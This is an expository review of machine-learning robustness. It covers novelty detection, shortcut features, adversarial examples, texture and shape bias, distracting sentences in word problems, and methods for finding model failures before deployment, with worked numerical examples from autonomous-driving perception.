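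So even "new to U3HS" depends on which quantity engineers measure. On the same Indian streets, they get a nearly perfect alarm from the network's features but a badly misleading one from its average uncertainty. It seems best to say which quantity a claim of novelty is based on.

### New, harmful and detectable

An alarm for new inputs is useful for safety only if novelty is related to harm. Schmidt and colleagues tested this at three densities of fog. They measured harm by how well the networks labelled familiar things such as roads and cars. For each category, they divided the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to it by the number that belonged to it in either the network's output or the true labels. They then averaged the results over categories. A perfect score is 100.

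| Fog density | AUROC of the novelty score | Labelling score, Prior2Former | Labelling score, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The fog became easier to detect as it did more damage. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the weak result for light fog may be misleading, since light fog matters less. They add that it is hard to detect because it is close to the training data, so by their definition it is barely a corner case.

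This is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The reported correlations between detection and labelling exceed 0.9 in magnitude, but each comes from only three fog levels. Any two quantities that change steadily with the fog would correlate strongly over three points. The defence of the light-fog result is also somewhat circular. If low density defines novelty and a density estimate detects it, any input the detector misses can be excused as not really new.

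The relationship also depends on which harm one measures. On the task of finding obstacles in fog, U3HS produced the most false positives in the lightest fog, where the AUROC of the novelty score was only 60.5%. In the densest fog, the AUROC was 88.2% and there were slightly fewer false positives. An alarm that did not go off in light fog would have missed the conditions in which this network produced the most false positives.

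The paper doesn't report how well U3HS labels A2D2 images. The 99.86% shows that they differ from Cityscapes images in U3HS's features, but U3HS may label them just as well. In that case, a manufacturer that fitted a new camera to its cars would get a useless alarm on almost every image. If U3HS labels them much worse, the same alarm could prevent accidents. To find out, engineers have to label some of the new images themselves and measure U3HS's errors.

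Conversely, an input can be dangerous without being new to the model. No novelty score will flag the mislabelled road workers, because the training data contains thousands of similar images. A system's response to an alarm can also cause harm, as when SMIRK did not brake for the construction worker because its check had rejected him as unfamiliar.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Cityscapes has only a few thousand carefully labelled street scenes. Hundreds of millions of pictures from the web include bears, haze, blur and images from thousands of different cameras. A model trained on them may group things much as people do, and the disagreements described so far may be limited to models trained on small data sets.

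Li and colleagues argue that blur, noise and compression are no longer new to models trained on web-scale data. They easily found pictures with these flaws in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images. Many models also now do well on ImageNet-C, an older test made of photographs with the same flaws. The researchers also calculated a distance between collections of images, and found that ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION while their own distorted pictures were about 70 units away. They calculated this distance from a particular network's features, so it measures novelty only relative to how that network represents images.

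They then compared 58 models with 19 people who sorted the new distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as birds, boats and chairs, in 11,400 trials. The best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three. So models can cope with inputs that are almost certainly new to them, sometimes better than people can.

To test whether the models also worked like people, Li and colleagues compared mistakes. Their measure, error consistency, is

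κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Say that a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and share about 4 of their 20 mistakes. If they share 10, κ is about 0.4, and if they share all 20, it is 1. Between people and models, Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4, much the same as earlier work had found for older models. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

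That conclusion may be too strong, because κ can't be high when one observer is much better than the other. Suppose the person gets 70 of 100 pictures right and the model gets 95. Even if the person also made all 5 of the model's mistakes, they would agree on only 75 pictures. The expected agreement is again 68%, so κ could be at most 0.22. This maximum falls as models overtake people, so κ could stay in the same range over the years even if their mistakes were becoming somewhat more alike.

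Xu and colleagues also looked at which wrong answer each observer gave. They used existing data on 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four participants for each. If two people both mistake a blurred dog for a cat, they probably relied on similar features. The same comparison works for a model that is better overall, using the pictures it gets wrong.

On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to people by this measure, so some of what misleads people also misleads models. On strongly distorted pictures, models usually matched people less well, though people also agreed less with one another. At both levels of distortion, people agreed with each other more than with almost any model, as measured by κ. Models trained on pictures together with text were the closest to people overall, but none reached the level of agreement between people.

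More data therefore seems to remove disagreements that come from different experience faster than those that come from different descriptions. Haze is no longer new to a model trained on a million hazy pictures, but the model may still tell a boat from a bird by features that no person would mention. Training with text may bring the descriptions closer, since captions record what people think is worth mentioning. Xu and colleagues suggest this but can't separate the effect of training from that of a network's design. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones may be closer to people, although a model that makes far fewer mistakes than people can't make all the same ones.

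## Why models use features that people consider irrelevant

A model can depend on features that no person would mention because training measures only the average error of its answers, not how it reached them. Any feature that predicts the label helps lower that error, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

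A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what people intend the model to learn. If nearly every photograph of a boat includes water, a model can often label boats correctly by recognising water.

### Two cues

Suppose a model must tell people from road signs, and half its training images show a person and half show a sign. The outline, which a human would use, agrees with the label in 90% of the images, because some figures are partly hidden. The colour agrees in 95%, because 95% of the signs are yellow and only 5% of the people wear yellow. The two cues are independent within each class, so a person with an unclear outline is no more likely than others to wear yellow.

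The best way to combine independent cues is to add them up, each with a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right:

outline: ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2

colour: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9

score = 2.2 × outline + 2.9 × colour

Each cue counts as +1 if it suggests a person and −1 if it suggests a sign, and the model outputs "person" when the score is above 0. Even a very simple model will learn roughly these weights if trained on enough of these images.

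The model follows the colour whenever the two cues conflict, because 2.9 is more than 2.2, so the outline affects the model's confidence but never its answer. The model is right on 95% of the training images, while a model that used only the outline would be right on 90%. The model that follows colour would also do better on new images from the same streets.

Now suppose the model goes to work where people and signs are equally likely to be yellow, perhaps near roadworks. Its accuracy falls to 50%, although the outlines are as clear as before and an observer would see ordinary people and ordinary signs. A model that used only the outline would still be right 90% of the time. The model's confidence becomes misleading too:

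| | Confidence | Right in training | Right when colour is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 99.4% | 99.4% | 90% |
| Cues conflict | 68% | 68% | 10% |

The cues conflict in 14% of the training images but in half of the new ones. For people in yellow, the score is at most 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the model classifies all of them as signs.

Real models have many more features, so they rarely depend on a shortcut this completely. If the model also has a third cue, such as movement, that is right 80% of the time and has a weight of 1.4, outline and movement together outweigh colour, 3.6 to 2.9. Accuracy is then 96.7% in training and 85% where colour is uninformative. The drop is much smaller than with two cues, but the model still does worse there than it would with the outline alone. More images from the same streets would not help, because training on them would still give colour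 a weight of 2.9.

### People in yellow

The early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing may have learned a shortcut of this kind. Koopman explains that fair-weather data contains nobody in a yellow raincoat, so the system treated anything yellow as a road sign. Koopman (2026) also lists people in yellow among the "novel attributes of common objects" that can cause trouble.

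Koopman's account is plausible but very short. He gives the details in a footnote, without naming the system or saying how many people it missed. The facts also fit a simpler explanation, in which the system had never been trained on people in bright yellow and would have had as much trouble with bright purple. If it had learned to associate yellow with signs, it should have detected the same people more easily in purple. Koopman doesn't report such a comparison.

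Adding pictures of people in yellow might fix the problem under either explanation. But a system that mistakes yellow things for signs may also mistake a yellow van for one, and pictures of people would not necessarily prevent that.

Koopman also asks how a car would classify a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. The sign and the student's outline are both legitimate cues, and a person knows at once which one to act on. A model has to learn this from examples, and T-shirts like this are rare.

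### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas and colleagues investigated whether models rely on patterns that people can't see. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make mistakes. They proposed that the alterations change features that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the mistakes as malfunctions that better models would not have.

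"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label. If the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the feature's value, a useful feature has a positive average of y × f(x). In the road-sign example, this average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for colour and 0.8 for the outline. A feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts well on ordinary images, but tiny changes to those images can reverse its correlation with the label.

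To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a set of photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and picked a target class, say "cat".
3. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that the network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
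5. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with their true labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so that all the dogs became "cats", for example. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and a selection of classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs was:

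| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because everything a person can see in that training set supports the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible content would call every dog a cat and score close to 0% on ordinary photographs, while random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned the faint "cat" pattern from altered pictures of dogs and recognized it in real pictures of cats. The pattern can't be an accident of the training photographs, because the test photographs were new.

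*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published the same year, showed that visible features explain part of the result for random targets. Suppose a visible cue has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the pictures labelled "cat" include as many cats as dogs, so the cue averages 0 before the alteration and 0.1 after it. A network can learn from that small difference. Goh attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to visible features. The fixed version doesn't have this problem because all the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, so the cue averages −0.9 after the alteration and still indicates a dog.

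In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas alterations made by the standard method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own alterations, the network trained on the relabelled pictures scored only 2.5% on ordinary photographs, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

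He also showed that a model can be fragile even when the data has no hidden patterns. His network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. By the time it had memorised the wrong labels, small changes to the images could reverse almost all of its answers. A sensible rule would have withstood changes about 90 times as large.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are plain errors and said they had never meant to deny it. They also did not claim that the data alone is responsible for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive features from those that don't, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs".

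None of the replies refutes the claim that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't see and that predict the label well enough for a network to learn from them. How heavily networks rely on such patterns relative to visible content is less certain. When Nakkiran used the standard method with fixed targets, his results depended on how he limited the size of the alterations. Under one limit, the new network gave the answer that matched the hidden pattern 33.2% of the time and the answer that matched the visible content 27.3% of the time. Under the other, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

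The hidden patterns may also be useful only for certain kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. The paper describes the patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This fits the mechanism, since training without labels doesn't reward a feature for predicting labels.

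### Texture and shape

Texture is easier to study than hidden patterns because people can see it and researchers can change it. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. They used software to make pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. Many researchers took this to mean that such networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape.

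Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in the experiment. The "texture" also contained colours and bits of outline, so a network that chose the clock may have recognised parts of clocks. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

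Instead of making cues conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into 9 tiles and shuffled them to destroy the overall shape, or into 36 tiles to destroy local shape too. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and they removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

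| | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 with basic training relies mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. When they divided images into 36 tiles and shuffled them, the network lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. It should have lost little if it recognised objects mainly by texture, because each tile keeps its texture. Modern training considerably reduced the dependence on local shape in a network of the same design, so the design alone can't be the cause.

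The title of their paper claims slightly more than the table supports. With less texture, ResNet50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. This network depends on texture much more than people do, even though texture is not its main feature.

The road-sign model shows what each kind of experiment can miss. A conflict test shows which cue the model follows when the two disagree. The model follows colour every time, so the outline seems hardly to matter, although the weights of 2.9 and 2.2 are not far apart. A suppression test shows whether the model can manage without a cue. When the test makes colour neutral, the model uses the outline and is right 90% of the time, which is about 95% of its original accuracy. When the test makes the outline neutral, the model loses no accuracy. Neither cue then seems important, because the model can use the other one instead.

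Burgert and colleagues partly dealt with this by suppressing two features at once. Performance was best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very poor with only colour.

Making a cue neutral is also hard. In a black-and-white photograph no sign is yellow, so the road-sign model would call everything a person and be right half the time. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled tiles have hard edges that the original picture lacked, and that these edges may cause some of the networks' errors. They add that some of the ready-made networks they tested may have trained on similarly altered pictures, which could explain part of the advantage of modern training. They also chose most of the pictures because another ResNet50 was very confident about them. Such pictures probably contain plenty of cues, so losing one may matter less than it would in a typical photograph.

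Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet50 on other kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. This would be expected if networks learn whatever features predict the label, since a field seen from above has a distinctive surface but no standard outline.

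### Irrelevant sentences

Adding something irrelevant can also mislead a model. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes an experiment in which researchers pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room. A network that had recognised the furniture then called a chair a couch and no longer detected a cup, although some of the objects it got wrong were far from the elephant. These errors need not come from a shortcut, since elephants don't predict couches. John Tsotsos, one of the researchers, explained that by the last layers of such a network, every feature can interfere with every output.

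The equivalent for language models is an irrelevant sentence in a problem. In an invented example, a baker makes 20 loaves, gives away 4 and sells the rest for $3 each, so she earns (20 − 4) × 3 = $48. Adding that five of the loaves are slightly smaller doesn't change the answer, but a model may subtract them and get $33. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a sentence like this could reduce accuracy by up to 65%.

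Models may use irrelevant numbers because they have learned a shortcut. Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so the rule "use all the numbers" predicts the right calculation most of the time. It is a conjecture that language models learn this rule from their training data, but it fits what Qu and Gomes found in Llama 3.3 70B. According to their analysis, the model first drops story details such as names, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers, and finally calculates. Irrelevant sentences caused errors at the planning stage, which Qu and Gomes traced to a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Strengthening some of these heads corrected about half of the failures without retraining, so for those problems, at least, the model already contained what was needed to find the right answer.

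*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also reports that models attend much more to irrelevant text when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention causes the errors, because a model might attend to irrelevant text when it is already having trouble with the question. Qu and Gomes have stronger evidence because changing the attention heads changed the answers.

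The harm an irrelevant sentence does depends on the model and the test. In *DAGGER* (2026), irrelevant sentences in Bengali mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most harmful sentences gave numbers for people or things related to the subject of the problem. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they produced about five times as much text. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy after two irrelevant additions.

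Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini on 100 school problems in English, adding increasing amounts of irrelevant or unnecessary text. She counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. GPT-4o mini collapsed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the added text well. Gemini's trouble in *BanglaMATH* could come from the language or from harder problems, but we can't tell which from these two studies.

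The performance of all four models collapsed when the added text contained contradictory instructions. This text is less clearly irrelevant, since developers train language models to follow instructions and the model has to determine which ones to follow.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help models ignore irrelevant details. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models that answer questions about pictures with versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often, especially in wrong answers, and often treated them as evidence. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to rule out an irrelevant detail, but also to base later steps on it.

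None of these models is a current flagship, and published results for the newest ones are hard to find. Academic testing often lags behind new releases, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the most common main model in evaluation papers published in early 2026. Newer models may well have less trouble with an irrelevant sentence in a school problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash coped with this and GPT-4o mini did not, but they may still have trouble in longer and less familiar tasks.

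### When an unnoticed feature is good evidence

People judge which features are irrelevant, and they can be wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss hidden patterns in photographs because our eyesight or minds cannot detect them. These patterns still help to predict the labels of new pictures. On this view, a network is not at fault for using them.

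This is a good objection to the word "irrelevant", and Ilyas and colleagues partly agree with it, since they call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" that depends on which changes people consider small. But the objection doesn't show that such features are safe to rely on. That depends on whether a feature keeps predicting the label where the system is used, and people can fail to notice a feature whether or not it does.

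In the road-sign example, the model always follows colour, so its accuracy after deployment is q, the share of cases where colour agrees with the label. Following the outline alone gives 90% accuracy. If q falls from 95% to 92%, following colour is still the better choice, even though people would call it a shortcut, but it becomes the worse choice if q falls below 90%.

An average can hide the difference. Suppose a tenth of the cases are at roadworks, where colour is uninformative, and the rest resemble the training data. The model's accuracy is then

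0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905

which is slightly better than the outline alone. Yet at roadworks the model is wrong half the time, and it misses every worker in yellow. The best policy would be to use the outline at roadworks and colour everywhere else, which would raise accuracy to 94.5%. A model can't learn that from data without roadworks.

The features that people choose can stop working too, as the position of an animal's feet did when Volvo's system met kangaroos.

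A feature can be reliable on ordinary images and still make the system easier to fool. To guard against this, developers can train a network on the small alteration of each image that most misleads it, instead of on the original. In the road-sign example, if an attacker could always reverse the colour but never the outline, the network would learn to give colour no weight, and its accuracy on ordinary images would fall from 95% to 90%. Ilyas and colleagues show that a similar trade-off can arise in theory, though not for every kind of data. Whether robustness justifies losing five percentage points of accuracy depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

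The best reason to prefer features that people understand is that we can often predict when they will fail. An engineer who knows that a detector treats yellow things as signs can guess, before anyone gets hurt, that it will have trouble with yellow raincoats and roadworks. If the detector depends on a faint pattern that nobody can see or describe, she has to wait for test results to learn where it fails.

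## Finding surprising scenarios with people and with models

To find its system's failures before they hurt anyone, a company can ask people to predict them, pay people to search for them, or use software to pick out suspicious recordings. Each method is better at finding some failures than others, because a scenario can be new to people, to the model, to both or to neither. In the earlier examples, a bear in a residential street was new to both, light haze was new only to the model, a car painted like a pizza was new only to people, and the mislabelled road workers were new to neither.

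### Predicting which pictures fool a model

Models use features that people ignore, which might make their mistakes hard for people to foresee. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) tested this in *When will AI misclassify?*, which reports five experiments with natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that many different recognition systems misclassify. For example, a system might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

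In the first experiment, people with no special knowledge accurately predicted which photographs machines would get wrong. In the next three, they also predicted what the wrong answer would be, so they were not just picking out unusual pictures. In all four experiments, people chose between two options. In the fifth, pictures appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, as they would for someone reviewing footage, and people could still predict the errors.

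This is good evidence against the strong claim that people can't foresee model failures. But Nartker and his co-authors suggest that people do it by sensing how hard a picture is to classify, which limits what they can foresee. Anyone can see that a straw umbrella looks a bit like a broom. But a street in haze that people barely notice looks no harder to recognise, so they have no warning that a model might fail on it. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that people tend to assume an AI decides as they do, which helps them foresee the umbrella error but misleads them about the haze.

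The choice of pictures matters too. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes one collection of natural adversarial images, made up of internet photographs in 200 categories that exploit networks' weaknesses, such as their reliance on colour and texture. Pictures that fool many different systems probably contain something visibly misleading. The experiments do not show whether people can predict a mistake that only one system makes on a picture that looks easy.

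The number of options also affects how well people seem to predict a network's labels. In an earlier study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 artificial patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they agreed with the network 74% of the time, but with 48 options they agreed only 10% of the time, according to a reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. Both figures are above chance (50% and about 2%). A reviewer who has to guess the network's answer without a short list is in a situation closer to the one with 48 options.

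Two-option tests don't reflect how rare errors are in practice. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of the pictures a model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. If half the pictures are errors, 80% of her flags are correct. If only one in a hundred is an error, then in 10,000 pictures she flags 80 of the 100 errors but also 1,980 of the 9,900 correct answers, so fewer than 4% of her flags are correct.

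Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, used pictures that nobody had chosen for fooling a model. Six of the researchers and a group of paid workers rated how typical 10,000 photographs were of their category. They found 1,925 atypical, including a muffin in a glass. Three networks did worse on the atypical pictures:

| Network | Right on typical pictures | Right on atypical pictures |
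|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 63.9% | 42.8% |
| VGG19 | 55.7% | 23.0% |
| InceptionV3 | 57.7% | 39.0% |

So people's sense of what is unusual helps predict errors, but most errors occur on pictures they consider typical. If these rates held for all 10,000 photographs, DenseNet121 would make about 1,100 errors on atypical pictures and 2,900 on typical ones, because there are four times as many typical pictures. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues write that the networks got only a few typical pictures wrong, but their figures give error rates of 36% to 44% for those pictures. In one case, the network answered "firefighter" for a picture of a bird on a beach near a red boat, probably because of the boat's colour.

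The exact share is uncertain because the networks were tested on only 13 of the 23 categories. Software had also already picked the 10,000 photographs as likely to be atypical, so even the "typical" ones may have been harder than average.

### Predicting the errors of language models

People who use a language model have to guess which questions it can answer, usually after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses in a survey. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

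For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. Seeing one failure therefore does little to prepare them for others, unless the questions seem related. Their revisions were consistent enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would change their minds.

A better model can do worse than a weaker one when people choose what to ask it. Vafa and his co-authors imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly believes that the first can do only arithmetic, so she asks it nothing else and gets no wrong answers. She assumes that the second can do all mathematics, and if she divides her questions equally among the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

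They found a similar effect with real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident about the largest models after short interactions, and models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. A study published in *Nature* the same year found that questions that were easier for people were also easier for language models, but that the models weren't fully reliable at any level of difficulty. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release for that study, one of the researchers says that people rely too much on models and can't recognise incorrect results.

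Those models are now old. Newer studies mostly compare what people find hard with what models get wrong, which is a less direct test than asking people for predictions. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately when experts had rated the experiments as easier and more predictable. The experts' ratings were a much better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings.

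*The Shared Word* (2026) found the same tendency in Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three human judgements were correct and 17.8% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group, so their difficulty for people would have been a poor reason not to give them to this model.

Errors on easy questions are more worrying than errors on hard ones, since people have no reason to check the answers. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models puzzles in which they had to find words that fit rules about letters. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each of them 98.3% of the time. Both words have doubled consonants, which may partly explain the errors.

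*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which language models marked short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with them. Human markers disagree when a question or marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas models often fail because of children's spelling or the way software splits words into pieces. People's sense of difficulty is useful for ranking many tasks, but it is least useful when a model fails because of something people don't notice.

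### Searching for failures

Experts can search for failures more systematically with a hazard analysis. They take each function of the system and ask what would happen if it were absent, late, wrong or present when it should not be. For a pedestrian detector, asking about "late" might make them think of a child who steps out from behind a parked van. Testers can then use the listed conditions as columns in a covering array to try them in combination as well.

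Experts who know the equipment can list conditions that nobody would find odd, such as a lens slightly out of focus. But they can only list what they think of, and listing a condition doesn't ensure that the training data includes it. SMIRK's developers had listed male road workers and still had none in their training images. It would have helped to check the data against the list before training.

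Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost proposed a different kind of search in *Beat the machine* (2011), in which people look for examples that a model will get wrong. The targets are "unknown unknowns", inputs on which the model is confident but wrong. These are hard to find by other means because the model's own scores don't indicate the errors. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues describe *Beat the machine* as an early attempt to have people gather difficult examples from public sources.

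Payment can direct the search towards errors that the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a searcher earns a dollar multiplied by the model's confidence in its wrong answer, and nothing if the answer is right. An error made with 55% confidence earns 55 cents. The model that gave a road worker a 2% probability of being a pedestrian was 98% sure that there was no pedestrian, so the searcher who finds him earns 98 cents. If she tries a few more workers and gets paid each time, she has found a pattern, even if she doesn't know that the labels were wrong.

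The same payment creates two problems. A searcher who finds one weakness can submit a hundred nearly identical pictures of it, so the company should pay less for each repeat. She also has a reason to submit ambiguous pictures and insist that the model is wrong, so a second person should check the right answer without seeing the model's output or the payment. Even then, the pictures searchers find don't measure how often the model fails in use, because searchers look where they expect the model to fail.

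Software can help searchers decide where to look for errors. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues describe a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) that groups data by similar features, then balances trying new groups against returning to those where errors have turned up. This works best if errors cluster, as earlier studies found they often do. Clustering also makes errors easier to describe in words.

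### Distance from the training data

Software can search recordings without waiting for anyone to think of a scenario. One approach is to flag inputs that lie far from the training data in the model's own features. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed such a measure in 2019 and called it surprise adequacy. One version of it works as follows:

1. Run the new input through the model, and note both its label and the values of its features at a chosen layer.
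2. Find the nearest training example to which the model gives the same label. Call the distance a.
3. From that training example, find the nearest one with a different label. Call this distance b.
4. Calculate surprise = a / b.

Suppose a model has two features and labels two new images "pedestrian". The nearest training pedestrian to both is at (12, 12), and the nearest sign to that pedestrian is at (18, 20). The pedestrian and the sign are √(6² + 8²) = 10 apart. The first new image is at (12, 13), so its distance from the pedestrian is 1 and its surprise is 0.1. The second is at (0, 7), so its distance is √(12² + 5²) = 13 and its surprise is 1.3. A reviewer would look at the second image first.

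Dividing by b accounts for how far apart the labels are. A distance of 5 matters more if the nearest sign is 6 units away than if it is 100 units away. Dividing also keeps the result the same when every feature is doubled. But multiplying only one feature by 100 can change which images look surprising, as with the density scores.

This method needs no labels for the new recordings, and it can catch things people would not notice, such as haze. Like the density scores, it will also flag harmless changes, such as a new camera, and miss the mislabelled road workers, whose images resemble thousands in the training data.

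### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to run several models on the same recordings and flag any recording on which they disagree. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong, whereas a high surprise score does not guarantee an error.

Comparing two models' answers finds fewer errors when the models share more of them. Suppose each model makes 50 errors on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the errors are independent, the models share only two or three and disagree on about 95 questions, which include nearly all of the first model's errors. If they share 40 errors, they disagree on only 20 questions, which include just 10 of the first model's errors. Someone who counts only disagreements would think the second result is better, even though each model makes 50 errors in both cases.

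Models share many errors. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that every model in one experiment misclassified the same 823 skin images. If every image had been equally likely to be misclassified, chance would have produced between zero and three such images. Real images differ in difficulty, so some overlap was inevitable, but 823 is still a large number. If the models all gave the same wrong answer on these images, comparing their answers would not have flagged any of the images.

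Using different kinds of network may not help much. *ImageNet-X* found that models failed in similar ways regardless of their design or training set size. In the letter-puzzle experiment, the models agreed more with each other about which puzzles were hard than any of them did with people. Models trained on the same wrong labels will probably also make the same mistakes, such as not classifying road workers as pedestrians.

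Comparing different sensors or separately labelled data sets should therefore be more useful than training the same network again. A laser scanner and a camera's model are less likely to fail for the same reason than two training runs of one network, so the scanner may detect something the size of a person where the camera's model finds nobody.

Because models share weaknesses, a failure in one model is a good test for another, as Wan and Wang found with their altered photographs and questions.

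### Comparing an image with a degraded copy

Engineers can also compare a model's output on an image with its output on a copy that has a little blur or haze added. If the change is too slight to alter what a person would recognise, the output should stay the same. If the model detects a pedestrian in only one of the two images, it is wrong about one of them, and engineers can discover this without labelling either.

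The table gives invented scores for four people. The model reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.448, as SMIRK does.

| Person in the image | Original score | Score after slight blur | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, in the open | 0.97 | 0.94 | No |
| Nearby, beside a light pole | 0.52 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 200 metres away | 0.46 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Road worker, in a model trained on wrong labels | 0.02 | 0.02 | No |

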